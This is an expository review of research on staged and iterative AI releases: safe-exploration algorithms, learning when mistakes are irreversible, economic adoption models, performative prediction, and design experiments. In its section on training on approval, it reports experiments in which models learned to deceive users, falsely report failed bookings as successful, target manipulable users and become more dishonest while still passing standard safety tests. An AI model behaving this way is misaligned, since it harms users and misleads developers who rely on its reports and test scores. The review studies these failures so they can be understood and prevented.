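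These calculations treat the risk from each release as independent, but the risks may all depend on one shared unknown. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a whole family of models is dangerous, in which case each release has a 10% chance of disaster. Otherwise the family is harmless. The first release again has a 1% risk, but the total risk over twenty releases is now 8.8% instead of 18%, because each release without a disaster makes it less likely that the family is dangerous. After twenty such releases, the probability that the family is dangerous has fallen from 10% to 1.3%.

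In this case, a good record is evidence about that family, but a model with new abilities may not belong to it.

### Searching only among safe options

A stricter approach is to rule out unsafe trials altogether. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm for this kind of search. One application was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice could be painful.

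SafeOpt needs a safety threshold, at least one option already known to be safe, and a limit on how sharply safety can change between similar options. After each test, it uses this limit to calculate the worst case for similar options. An option whose worst case is above the threshold counts as safe to test, and testing it may show that others are safe too. Among the safe options that might be the best or might extend the safe set, SafeOpt tests the one with the greatest uncertainty.

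Suppose Heron has nine settings for questions about doses. At setting 1 it refuses them, and at setting 9 it answers after thorough checks. At the settings in between, it answers more and more questions, but the checks become thorough only near setting 9. The invented scores below measure safety, with a threshold of 50. The developer doesn't know the scores in advance but knows that neighbouring settings differ by at most 10 points.

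| Setting | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 70 | 68 | 62 | 54 | 47 | 46 | 56 | 66 | 76 |

The developer starts at setting 1, which scores 70. Setting 2 must score at least 60 and setting 3 at least 50, so both are safe to try. Setting 3 scores 62, so setting 4 must score at least 52. But setting 4 scores only 54, which means setting 5 could score as low as 44, and the search ends. The best setting the developer can reach is setting 1. Setting 9 is safer, but settings 5 and 6 lie between it and the settings the developer can safely try.

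A safe setting can also be a barrier. If setting 5 scored 55, it would be safe, but the developer still couldn't show this from setting 4 and would have to stop there.

Sui and colleagues proved that, with high probability, SafeOpt never tries an option below the threshold and finds one close to the best it can safely reach. They also showed that no safe algorithm is guaranteed to find the best option overall. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) presents a later method that is also designed to find the best option only within the largest safe set reachable from the starting point.

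This trap is harsher than the one in Levinthal's rugged landscapes, because the developer is not allowed to pass through an unsafe configuration to reach a better one. To escape, it has to find a second safe starting point on the other side of the unsafe settings. If Heron's developer could show through private testing that setting 9 was safe, it could go there directly, and the public would never use settings 5 and 6. Good private testing is therefore more useful under a strict safety rule than in an ordinary search, because it can let the developer reach regions that cautious public releases never would.

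SafeOpt's guarantee depends on the limit being correct. A developer may have a good idea of how much a small change to a filter can affect safety. Any limit is harder to justify for a newly trained model with abilities the old one lacked. The threshold also applies to an option's average result, not to every result, so an option could pass easily and still cause a rare disaster.

### Why ordinary guarantees fail when mistakes are final

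SafeOpt's searcher starts with a safe option and a rule for judging its neighbours. Without some such help, the problem can't be solved. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, illustrated this with a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has to choose between two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever, with no way to tell which is which. Trying one doesn't help, because either choice is permanent.

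Most mathematical guarantees for learning avoid this problem by assuming that the learner can recover from any mistake. Some avoid it less obviously, by judging the learner only on how well it does after its past errors. A learner that has ended up in Hell meets that standard, because all its remaining choices are equally good.

The usual guarantee is that the average regret per trial approaches zero. In the batched bandit problem, a searcher that could adapt after each of a million users had a worst-case regret of about 1,000, or 0.001 per user. This is excellent if a unit of regret is one badly served customer, but it could mean about a thousand catastrophes if each unit is a catastrophe.

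Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore used a different measure. They multiplied together the chances of getting through each trial without a catastrophe. This is much more demanding, because even if each of a million trials is 99.9999% safe, the chance of getting through them all is only 37%.

They gave the learner a mentor, such as a human supervisor, who can show it what to do. They proved that, in the worst case, a learner that asks for help in a shrinking share of trials is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor could have avoided one every time. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, and knowing the right action in one gives no information about the others. There are too many regions to ask about, so the learner has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds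 a little risk, and over enough trials the probability of a catastrophe approaches certainty.

The outlook is better if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. The learner can then act alone in familiar situations and ask for help in unfamiliar ones. As the number of trials grows, the share in which it asks for help approaches zero, and so does its extra risk of catastrophe relative to the mentor's. The 2025 paper extended this result to learners whose actions permanently change their situation and that must also earn high rewards.

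These results concern the very long run, and progress towards them can be slow. In the 2024 paper, the bound on requests for help over T trials grows as T to the power (4n + 1)/(4n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound for a million trials is 100,000 requests with one feature and about 720,000 with ten. The corresponding bound on the extra risk of catastrophe is 1% with one feature and 52% with ten. A learner may do much better than these bounds in practice, but conversations with a frontier model differ in far more than ten ways.

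The learner in these papers is an AI system choosing its own actions, but a developer deciding what to release next faces a similar problem. The developer could ask for help by giving unfamiliar cases to specialists before the public encounters them. This only works if the specialists know what is safe, which is doubtful for abilities that no earlier model had. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

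*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) considers a learner that has no mentor but can protect itself by abstaining. A cautious algorithm can make the average regret approach zero, even though the expected harm from a single action may be unlimited. But the result requires that situations keep coming from the same distribution, and a widely used model is unlikely to meet that condition for long.

### Whether people learn from waiting or from use

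Economists have studied how fast a society should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. Their conclusions differ largely because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether it is harmful.

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it might cause a disaster at an unknown time. If it does, some of the sectors that have switched won't be able to switch back. The damage is proportional to how capable the technology has become.

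Their key assumption is that people learn about the danger over time, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many sectors have switched to the technology. Every year without a disaster makes one seem less likely, even if hardly anyone uses the technology. Waiting reduces output somewhat but provides information without exposing more of the economy to the danger. The best plan is therefore to begin with the sectors where a disaster would do least damage and add the others as confidence grows.

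This example applies the formula to invented figures. People discount the future at 5% a year. The old technology improves by 1% a year and the new one by 3%, and the new one is already 25% more productive. If the technology is dangerous, a disaster strikes after two years on average, and half of the sectors using it can't switch back. Damage is measured as a multiple of what a sector produces with the new technology. For simplicity, the productivity gap stays fixed.

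| Estimated chance that the technology is dangerous | Sectors that should switch |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 2% | Those with damage below 1.4 |
| 1% | Those with damage below 2.2 |
| 0.5% | Those with damage below 3.8 |

Moving down one row takes about 17 quiet months. The threshold rises by 0.4, then 0.8, then 1.6, so adoption starts late and accelerates.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that faster progress can be a reason to adopt more slowly. If the new technology in the example improved by 4% a year instead of 3%, the threshold at a 1% chance of danger would be 1.6 instead of 2.2. This is partly because the damage from a disaster would grow faster, and partly because a short delay loses only a small part of the benefits when most of them lie in the future.

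In this model, companies that bear only part of the damage adopt the technology too quickly. Taxes set separately for each sector could correct this. A government that can't set such taxes could still help by banning the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. For an AI model, this would mean staging a release by type of use as well as by number of users. For example, a developer might allow the model to help with essays from the start but bar its use in power stations for several years.

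*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that people learn about harm only from use. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of adoption, so 10% adoption gives a 10% chance.

Suppose that in each period full adoption brings a benefit of 1 and, if the technology is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 90% as much as the first. The table shows the best level of adoption in the first period.

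| Chance that the technology is harmful | If people can reverse adoption | If adoption is permanent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 30% | 100% | 59% |
| 35% | 100% | 46% |
| 45% | 100% | None |

If nobody could learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only when the chance of harm was below 33%. When people can reverse adoption, what they learn from it raises this limit to 49%, and it is best to adopt fully at once. (Gans's January 2024 draft has a sign error in the formula, but 49% follows from the draft's payoffs.) Society accepts an expected loss in the first period because it can stop if it finds evidence of harm. When adoption is permanent, there is a reason to hold back, although some early use can still be worthwhile for what it reveals.

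The assumption that learning is proportional to use fits rare harms best. When a trial is far too small to show a harm reliably, doubling its size nearly doubles the chance of seeing it. Small trials already reveal common harms, so the argument for releasing widely to learn depends mostly on rare ones. The argument is good if those harms are mild or the developer can undo them, but wide release is a very bad way to discover harms that are severe and permanent.

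Gans calls the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model "lab learning", because the model treats the technology as if people could evaluate it without using it. Testing by a limited group before general release falls somewhere between lab learning and learning through adoption. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) compares the value of such testing to developers with its value to society under different regulations. Gans counts their "beta testing" as learning that doesn't require adoption. For a frontier model, this is true of tests in a sealed environment, but a beta test with real users already exposes some people to harm.

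A developer that bears only part of the harm gains less from testing than society does, so it will tend to test too little. Regulators could require tests or make developers liable for the harm they cause. But *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) gives two reasons why liability can't fully solve the problem. The harm may come to light so far in the future that the threat of paying for it has little effect on decisions now. And because of limited liability, a company doesn't have to pay for all the damage from a large enough disaster.

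Koh and Sanguanmoo model a developer that learns privately as it develops a technology, and a regulator that doesn't know what the developer will learn or how quickly. They assume that development is irreversible and that the developer is always willing to go further than the regulator would like. They found that the rule with the best worst-case result is a fixed fee for taking part, no further tax on development, and a quota that the developer may not exceed.

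Below the quota, the developer can respond to what it learns. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the regulator, which is more cautious, would want it to stop too. The quota is for cases where the developer is optimistic enough to continue but the regulator, with the same information, would not be. For example, the developer might continue whenever it is at least 60% sure that the technology is safe, while the regulator would want to be 90% sure. A run of months without incident could keep the developer just above 60%, so it would never stop by itself.

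Koh and Sanguanmoo showed that this is the worst case for a wide class of rules without a quota, including a tax that rises in proportion to development. Without a quota, the expected loss to society can be unlimited. This way of learning is also realistic for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because every period without a disaster makes the developer more confident. The regulator can raise or lower the quota as it learns, but it has no sound basis for doing so if it relies entirely on developers for information, so it needs expertise of its own.

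*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) allows for learning from both use and waiting. Expanding a technology reveals more about it but can't be undone, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects may appear only after wide use and enough time. Koh and Sanguanmoo class the work of Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles with models of learning from use, contrary to Gans.

The paper proposes an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how much a company may expand the technology in each period, which changes as new information arrives. A company may always expand more slowly, and if it does so because waiting might bring bad news, society also benefits, since it has more to lose from the harm. The speed limit gives the best worst-case result whatever the company learns, and for a wide range of company preferences. It is also the only such rule that the regulator would never have reason to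 abandon later. The paper adds that waiting gives people time to learn about the harm and to reduce it, for example through safety research or new laws.

For AI releases, this means limiting how large a step developers can take in each period. A single large release would break any limit that allowed less than full access in the first period. A staged release could comply if developers waited for evidence from each expansion before starting the next. Iterative deployment could also comply if new versions didn't arrive faster than people could learn about the old ones. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

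They also wrote, in June 2026, that the 2023 call for a pause in giant AI experiments seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and further scaling had taught people a great deal. Their 2024 paper gives a reason for caution about this argument. If a technology's main danger is a rare and extreme disaster, its record will look as good as a safe technology's until the first disaster happens.

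## How users' reactions steer successive releases: theory and experiments

A developer learns from a release how people use a model, but the release also changes how they use it. People reword requests that a filter blocks, copy prompts that work, and get used to a certain style of answer. If the developer trains each new version on this behavior, each release affects the next one's training data.

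*Performative prediction* is the theory of models whose release changes the data they are later trained on. The field dates from a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues, but Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, traced the problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy it was about. Some predictions help make themselves true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video and displays it prominently, the visitor is more likely to watch it. Other predictions make themselves false, as when a traffic service predicts an empty road and drivers fill it.

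### Where repeated retraining ends up

A model is at a *stable point* if retraining it on the data its own release produces gives the same model. An *optimal point* is the model that does best once people have reacted to it. Let R(a, b) be the average loss of model a on the data people produce while model b is in use. A stable model s minimises R(a, s) over a, with users' behaviour held fixed. An optimal model minimises R(a, a), where behaviour changes with the model.

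The two can differ. Suppose Heron's developer can set the strictness s of a filter, and users disguise their questions about doses to get past it. The amount of disguise is d = 2 + s/2, so users disguise their questions more when the filter is stricter. The harm score is (s − d)² + 2d. The first term is the harm from a filter that is too lax or too strict for the questions it gets. The second term is the harm from Heron answering disguised questions less well, even when the filter judges them correctly.

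Before each release, the developer measures the current disguise and assumes it will stay the same. Under that assumption, the best choice seems to be s = d, which gives an expected harm of 2d.

| Release | Strictness | Disguise after release | Expected harm | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | – | 8 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | 7.25 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 7 | 7.56 |
| Eventually | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |

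The second release is optimal, but the developer doesn't stay there. The new data suggest that a strictness of 3 would reduce the harm to 6, but the harm rises to 7.25. Retraining ends at a strictness of 4, which is as harmful as having no filter.

At that stable point, the developer's forecast is correct, so nothing in the data suggests that another setting would be better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compared stable points to echo chambers for this reason. A developer can easily check whether it has reached a stable point by retraining and seeing whether anything improves. Checking whether the point is optimal is much harder, because data collected under one model generally don't show how people would react to another.

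Retraining is guaranteed to settle only if users' reactions are weak enough that ε < γ/β. ε is how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit, β is how strongly a change in the data can alter the direction of training, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss around its lowest point. Each full retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the Heron example, ε is 0.5 and both γ and β are 2, so the distance halves each time. If each unit of strictness caused 1.5 units of disguise instead, the developer would set the filter to 2, then 5, then 9.5, and never settle.

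### Releasing after every update or after many

*Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) compares two release schedules. *Greedy deploy* updates the model after a single observation and releases it immediately. *Lazy deploy* makes many updates between releases, each from a new observation, and the number of updates grows from one release to the next. Both reach the stable point if ε is less than γ/β.

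The table shows how many releases and observations are enough to bring the expected squared distance from the stable point down to one ten-thousandth. It leaves out constants and a small correction for lazy deploy. In the lazy schedules, k is the release number.

| Schedule | Releases | Observations |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Lazy, with intervals growing as k | 10,000 | 100 million |
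| Lazy, with intervals growing as k² | 100 | 1 million |
| Lazy, with intervals growing as k⁴ | 10 | 100,000 |

Lazy deploy can therefore need far fewer releases if it collects more data between them. This suits a developer who has plenty of conversations to learn from but for whom each release is expensive or risky. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also pointed out that having to adapt to a new model is a burden on users.

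Greedy deploy works better when people react weakly, because it uses each observation immediately and hardly disturbs the population. If they react strongly, each small greedy update changes their behaviour before the model has learned much about it. Lazy deploy then works better because it learns thoroughly from one population before disturbing it. The guaranteed speed of greedy deploy depends on γ − εβ, which shrinks to zero as reactions approach the limit.

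Two simulations supported this. In the first, the algorithms estimated an average that moved whenever they published a new estimate. Greedy deploy did better when the average moved only a little, and lazy deploy did better when it moved a lot. Short intervals between releases gave faster progress early on, but long ones gave better results in the end. The batched bandit results similarly favour small early batches and larger later ones.

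In the second simulation, a bank scored loan applicants, who altered their details to look more creditworthy. The theory covers values of ε below γ/β, which was about 0.01 here. Greedy deploy did better than lazy deploy with ε at 0.001, but lazy deploy did much better with ε at 100, far outside that range.

Both simulations measured how close the algorithms came to the stable point, which isn't necessarily a good one. It was also optimal in the first simulation, but it is not in the Heron example, where a developer that converged faster would only reach the worse setting sooner. The case for infrequent releases is therefore about efficiency and stability, and a developer needs separate evidence that the setting it converges to is safe.

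The theory also assumes that the loss has a single lowest point, which isn't true of neural networks. Li and Wai (2024) dropped this assumption in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*. They proved that both schedules approach a point where small changes to the model no longer reduce the loss on the current data, though some error remains. The bound on this error is proportional to ε for greedy deploy and to ε² for lazy deploy with long enough intervals. If people's reactions were a tenth as strong, the first bound would fall tenfold and the second a hundredfold.

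### When behaviour also changes for other reasons

The questions people ask Heron also change for reasons unrelated to its filter, such as a new drug or a flu epidemic. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) adds such changes to the theory. In its model, part of the data comes from people who react to the latest release, and the rest from a source the release doesn't affect.

Retraining settles more easily when a large share of people don't react to the model, because the condition then applies to ε multiplied by the share who do. In one version of the Heron example, the filter setting kept rising because each unit of strictness caused 1.5 units of disguise. If half the questions came from people whose disguise always stayed at 2, average disguise would rise by only 0.75 per unit of strictness, and the filter would settle at a strictness of 8.

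However, outside changes also move the stable point, so the developer has to keep following it. Lee and Zrnic showed that the extra loss from full retraining is at most a constant plus an amount proportional to the total distance the stable point moves. They tested this with credit data on 30,000 people. Increasing the unaffected share of the population reduced the extra loss when that group stayed the same, but increased it when the group changed at random every round.

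Their guarantee for lazy deploy has the same form, with an extra term that is smaller the faster the intervals grow. The guarantee for greedy deploy is weaker and useful only if the stable point's movements shrink toward zero quickly. Lee and Zrnic don't know whether greedy deploy is really worse in this situation or whether a better proof would close the gap.

They also analysed a way to look for the optimal point. The developer releases two slightly different versions, each to half the population, and moves towards the one that does better after people have reacted. If Heron's developer is stuck at a strictness of 4, it could try 3.5 and 4.5. The harm scores would be 7.56 and 8.56 respectively, so the developer would learn that it should relax the filter. It could never learn this from ordinary retraining.

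This works only if each group reacts to its own version. If users shared their tricks across the two groups, disguise would be about 4 in both and both versions would score 8.25, so the developer would learn nothing from comparing them. The guarantee also weakens as the number of adjustable settings grows, so the method is more practical for a few filter settings than for the billions of numbers inside a model.

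### Users' choices as an unwritten reward

Users can also shape the next model when its developer never asks for feedback. They post some of a model's answers online and discard others, and developers later collect web text to train new models. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) noted that GPT-3.5's training data came from a web that already contained GPT-3 text that users had chosen to share.

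They simulated this process with a small open model, Qwen3 4B, and three kinds of planning puzzle. In Blocksworld, the model rearranges stacks of blocks. In Rovers, it directs robots that collect samples and take pictures on Mars. In Sokoban, it pushes boxes through a maze, where a wrong push can trap a box permanently.

Each kind had 1,000 tasks of varying difficulty. The model tried them all, and a checking program stood in for users by keeping only the plans that worked. If several generations solved the same task, the researchers kept the shortest plan. They trained the next generation on the successful plans and the reasoning that led to them, including those from earlier generations. They repeated this for five generations and ran the whole experiment three times.

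| Puzzle | Solved by original model | First generation | Third generation | Fifth generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52 | 110 | 149 | 154 |
| Rovers | 41 | 131 | 207 | 206 |
| Sokoban | 33 | 58 | 80 | 97 |

The average number of solved tasks rose by 196% in Blocksworld and Sokoban and by 401% in Rovers. Most of the gain came in the first three generations, and even the fifth solved only 10% to 21% of the tasks. The model also became more consistent, solving 105 Rovers tasks in all three runs, up from 1.

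Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many with up to 35. The amount of reasoning changed little. The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so the results show a model improving by training on its own successful plans, without outside solutions.

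Selection accounted for most of the improvement. Without it, the fifth generation solved 79 Blocksworld tasks instead of 154, even though it trained on 4,017 outputs instead of 356. Earlier research had found that models trained repeatedly on unselected output eventually collapse, losing the rarer kinds of text. Corrêa and colleagues saw no sign of this in ten generations, but they don't know whether selection prevents collapse or only delays it.

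They also proved that this process is a form of reinforcement learning. REINFORCE, a standard method, makes each output more likely in proportion to its reward. If an output earns 1 when somebody keeps it and 0 otherwise, discarded outputs contribute nothing, and the update has the same direction as ordinary training on the kept outputs. If people keep 154 outputs out of 1,000, the REINFORCE update is 0.154 times the size of the ordinary one. Outputs from earlier generations fit the same formula, with a weight that depends on how likely each generation was to produce them.

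So whoever selects the outputs in effect sets a reward, even if nobody wrote one down. If Heron's users often post its confident answers about doses but rarely post its refusals, training on web text will make the next version refuse less. This could happen even if the developer's own safety training rewards refusals. Corrêa and colleagues warned about this kind of conflict, and about selection biases that build up over generations. Their experiment tested neither danger, because the program that stood in for users accepted a plan only if it worked, while real users can prefer a wrong answer.

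### Training on approval

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguished two ways a model can improve its results after release. It can *learn* what people are like, or *steer* them towards behaviour that improves those results. A model trained to win approval can do both, and it can also deceive people about what it has done.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested this early on with a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model talked to simulated users, who rated its answers thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained it on these ratings, collected new ratings for the updated model, and repeated this until approval stopped rising.

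In the first of four settings, users wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug abuse. In the second, they asked the model to book a ticket but did not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, they were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and in the fourth, they asked political questions.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged drug abuse and theft, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of harmful choices, and agreed with even the most extreme political views. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

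Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward these answers, so the experiment doesn't show how often real people would do so. More worryingly, when only 2% of the users seeking encouragement were easy to manipulate, the model learned to recognise them from what they revealed about themselves. It encouraged their harmful habits and gave everyone else proper advice. The model scored about the same as before training on standard tests of toxicity and *sycophancy* (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), so a developer that relied on average scores would have missed the problem.

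Competition can have a similar effect. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. In each setting, they used 1,024 real products, candidates or news articles for training and another 1,024 for testing. Twenty simulated people compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained the models on the preferred messages. A second method, text feedback, also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. Another AI model then checked the messages for deception and other harmful content.

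The table shows the results for text feedback. The gain is how far the trained model's win rate against the original rose above 50%.

| Setting | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | False or misleading messages, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
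| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The models became less honest in five of these six cases, although the researchers had told them to be truthful. Many of the changes are small, however. Qwen's misleading sales pitches rose from about 9 to 13 out of 1,024. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, from about 17 to 49. The abstract reports a 4.9% gain in votes alongside 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

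El and Zou repeated the experiment with audience members described by age, income and similar facts instead of by biographies. On average, misleading sales pitches still increased by 18% and populist election messages by 19%, relative to their original rates. False claims in election messages didn't increase on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So the effect depends on the audience as well as on the competition.

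Real people who compared product descriptions preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons. This confirms that the training made its pitches more persuasive, but the comparisons didn't test whether people would notice and punish false claims. The experiment also had only one round of training, so it can't show whether dishonesty keeps growing over successive releases.

More recently, researchers have disagreed about how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that flaws in human feedback can lead this training to favour agreement over accuracy, which would fit the sycophantic GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) instead measured sycophancy with three tests after each stage of training in three open models.

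Most of the measured behavior was already present before preference training began. By then, the models had learned from general text and from example answers, and their scores were at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. In one test, SmolLM3, the smallest model, agreed with users' stated opinions 71% of the time after general training, 92% after learning from examples, and still 92% after preference training.

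Yang and colleagues studied datasets that developers had prepared in advance, while the experiment by Williams and colleagues used live ratings, so both findings can be right. But a developer that stops training on thumbs-up ratings may still have a sycophantic model. If earlier models wrote some of the example answers and people chose the ones they liked, sycophancy could pass from one release to the next in the way Corrêa and colleagues described.

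### What developers do with feedback

In the experiments on approval and competition, the reward stays the same whatever the model learns to do. A real developer can remove bad examples, add safety training, change the reward or decide not to release a version.

Williams and colleagues tested two of these corrections. First, they mixed in standard safety data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it improved the model's scores on safety tests, so the model would have looked safer to its developer.

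The second correction used another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting, where the model had claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, it learned instead to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter didn't reliably recognise this as harmful.

Meta has described a much more elaborate process for the AI chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 versions. Meta tested the first seven internally and released the other eight to the public. The team filtered conversations for privacy and safety, and limited any one character to 3% of the data so that popular characters wouldn't dominate. The main reward came from trained annotators who compared answers. Users' reactions were only a supplement,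 because they remained noisy even after heavy filtering. The team also removed comparisons between answers that differed too much in length or number of emojis, so that the model wouldn't learn to win on such features.

Nie and colleagues compared each public version with a baseline in a seven-day trial on randomly chosen users. Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Over the series, the share of answers that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%. This is evidence that a developer can use repeated releases to make a model both more engaging and more obedient, which is a better outcome than the simulations might suggest.

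But Meta was trying to increase engagement, and a model can follow a character's instructions without being honest or good for the user. A seven-day trial would count a user who was becoming dependent on a character as a success. Ratings have the same weakness when harm takes time to appear. A traveller who believes a booking has gone through may give the model a thumbs up, then find out at the airport that there is no ticket. To learn from that mistake, the developer has to connect a later complaint to a conversation it had recorded as a success.

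## Experiments and field studies of iterative product development

In *sequential development*, which managers often call the waterfall method, a team decides what the product should do, then designs, builds, tests and releases it, going through each phase once. In *iterative development*, the team repeats a shorter cycle of building, testing and changing the product. Almost all software companies now use *agile* methods, which are iterative.

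Most laboratory experiments on iteration test in-house development, which can all take place before a single large release. Studies of companies with real customers come closer to iterative deployment, but those companies usually chose their own methods, so it is harder to tell whether the methods caused their success.

Nearly all of this research measures the quality of the final product but not the harm done by earlier versions. That makes sense for products such as advertisements, where a bad draft hurts nobody.

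### Testing one design repeatedly, or several at once

In *The Efficacy of Prototyping Under Time Constraints*, Dow, Heddleston and Klemmer (2009) asked 28 students to protect a raw egg from a fall, using pipe cleaners, rubber bands, popsicle sticks and similar materials. The students had 25 minutes to work on a design and 15 more to build the final version from fresh materials. One group got a full carton of eggs and encouragement to try test drops after 5, 10, 15 and 25 minutes. The other group got a single egg and wasn't allowed to test. The researchers then dropped each student's egg from one foot, two feet and so on until it broke.

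| Average height survived (feet) | Could test | Couldn't test |
|---|---|---|
| All students | 6.1 | 3.3 |
| Students who had done an egg drop before | 8.7 | 3.8 |
| Students who hadn't | 4.3 | 2.8 |

Beginners who could test did slightly better than experienced students who couldn't, so testing helped about as much as experience. But the students who couldn't test had no feedback at all, so the experiment shows only that testing is better than not testing, and all frontier developers already test their models before release. The experiment would have had to compare several quick tests with one thorough test to help developers choose between ways of releasing models.

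The students who tested also tended to stick with their first idea. One student's egg broke from a height of one foot. He added a platform and a parachute but kept the square wooden frame around the egg, which could easily have been cracking it. He learned from repeated testing that the design was bad but not why, and he kept improving the wrong parts, much like the developer in the rugged landscape that keeps tuning a filter it should remove.

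A second experiment tested a possible way to avoid this problem. In *Parallel Prototyping Leads to Better Design Results, More Divergence, and Increased Self-Efficacy* (Dow, Glassco and colleagues, 2010), 33 people each designed a web advertisement for a magazine. Everyone made five drafts and a final version, and got a short critique of each draft. The serial group got each critique before starting the next draft. The parallel group made three drafts before getting critiques of all three, then made two more and got critiques of those.

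The final advertisements ran on the social network MySpace for 15 days. The parallel group's advertisements got 445 clicks per million showings and the serial group's got 398. MySpace showed successful advertisements more often, so the fairest comparison is the first five days, when each group's advertisements had just under 80,000 showings. In those days the parallel group's advertisements got 44 clicks and the serial group's got 26. Magazine editors and advertising professionals also rated the parallel group's work higher, giving it 24.4 points out of 50 compared with 21.7 for the serial group's.

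These numbers are small, but *Comparing parallel and iterative prototyping strategies during engineering design*, a later study of engineering students, also found that parallel prototypes led to more successful designs and wider exploration. The participants seemed largely unaware of the benefit.

So more frequent feedback isn't always better. The parallel group got feedback only twice instead of five times, but it had several drafts to compare each time, and independent raters judged its drafts more varied. This fits the batched bandit strategy, which starts by trying every option. An AI developer can get much of this benefit without involving the public, by building several versions of a safeguard before it grows attached to any of them.

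The quality of the feedback matters too. In a follow-up with 30 people, Dow and colleagues gave some designers critiques chosen for their drafts, others critiques chosen at random, and the rest none. Each group's advertisements were shown about 49,500 times. They got 203 clicks in the group with chosen critiques, 157 in the group with random critiques, and 179 in the group with none. Random critiques may have been worse than none, although the gap between 157 and 179 could easily be chance. A developer that retrains on noisy user ratings could likewise go through many rounds without improving its model.

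### Switching between parts of a problem

The largest and most recent laboratory comparison of sequential and iterative work is *On Repeat* (Kagan, Jost and colleagues, 2026), a series of experiments with 638 people at a German university. Each task had two parts. The sequential group spent the first half of the time on one part and the second half on the other, while the iterative group could switch between them at any time. In the main experiments, pay depended on the lower of the two scores, because many products are only as good as their weakest component.

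| Task | Average score, sequential | Average score, iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Building crosswords from loose letters | 174 | 203 |
| Fitting ready-made words onto a small board | 81 | 97 |
| Running a lemonade stand, rugged landscape | 279 | 321 |
| Running a lemonade stand, smooth landscape | 304 | 301 |

In the lemonade game, players chose settings such as the price and opening hours, and saw the profit from each combination after three seconds. The best value of each setting depended on the other settings on the rugged landscape but not on the smooth one. Iterative work helped only on the rugged landscape, which is consistent with Levinthal's model.

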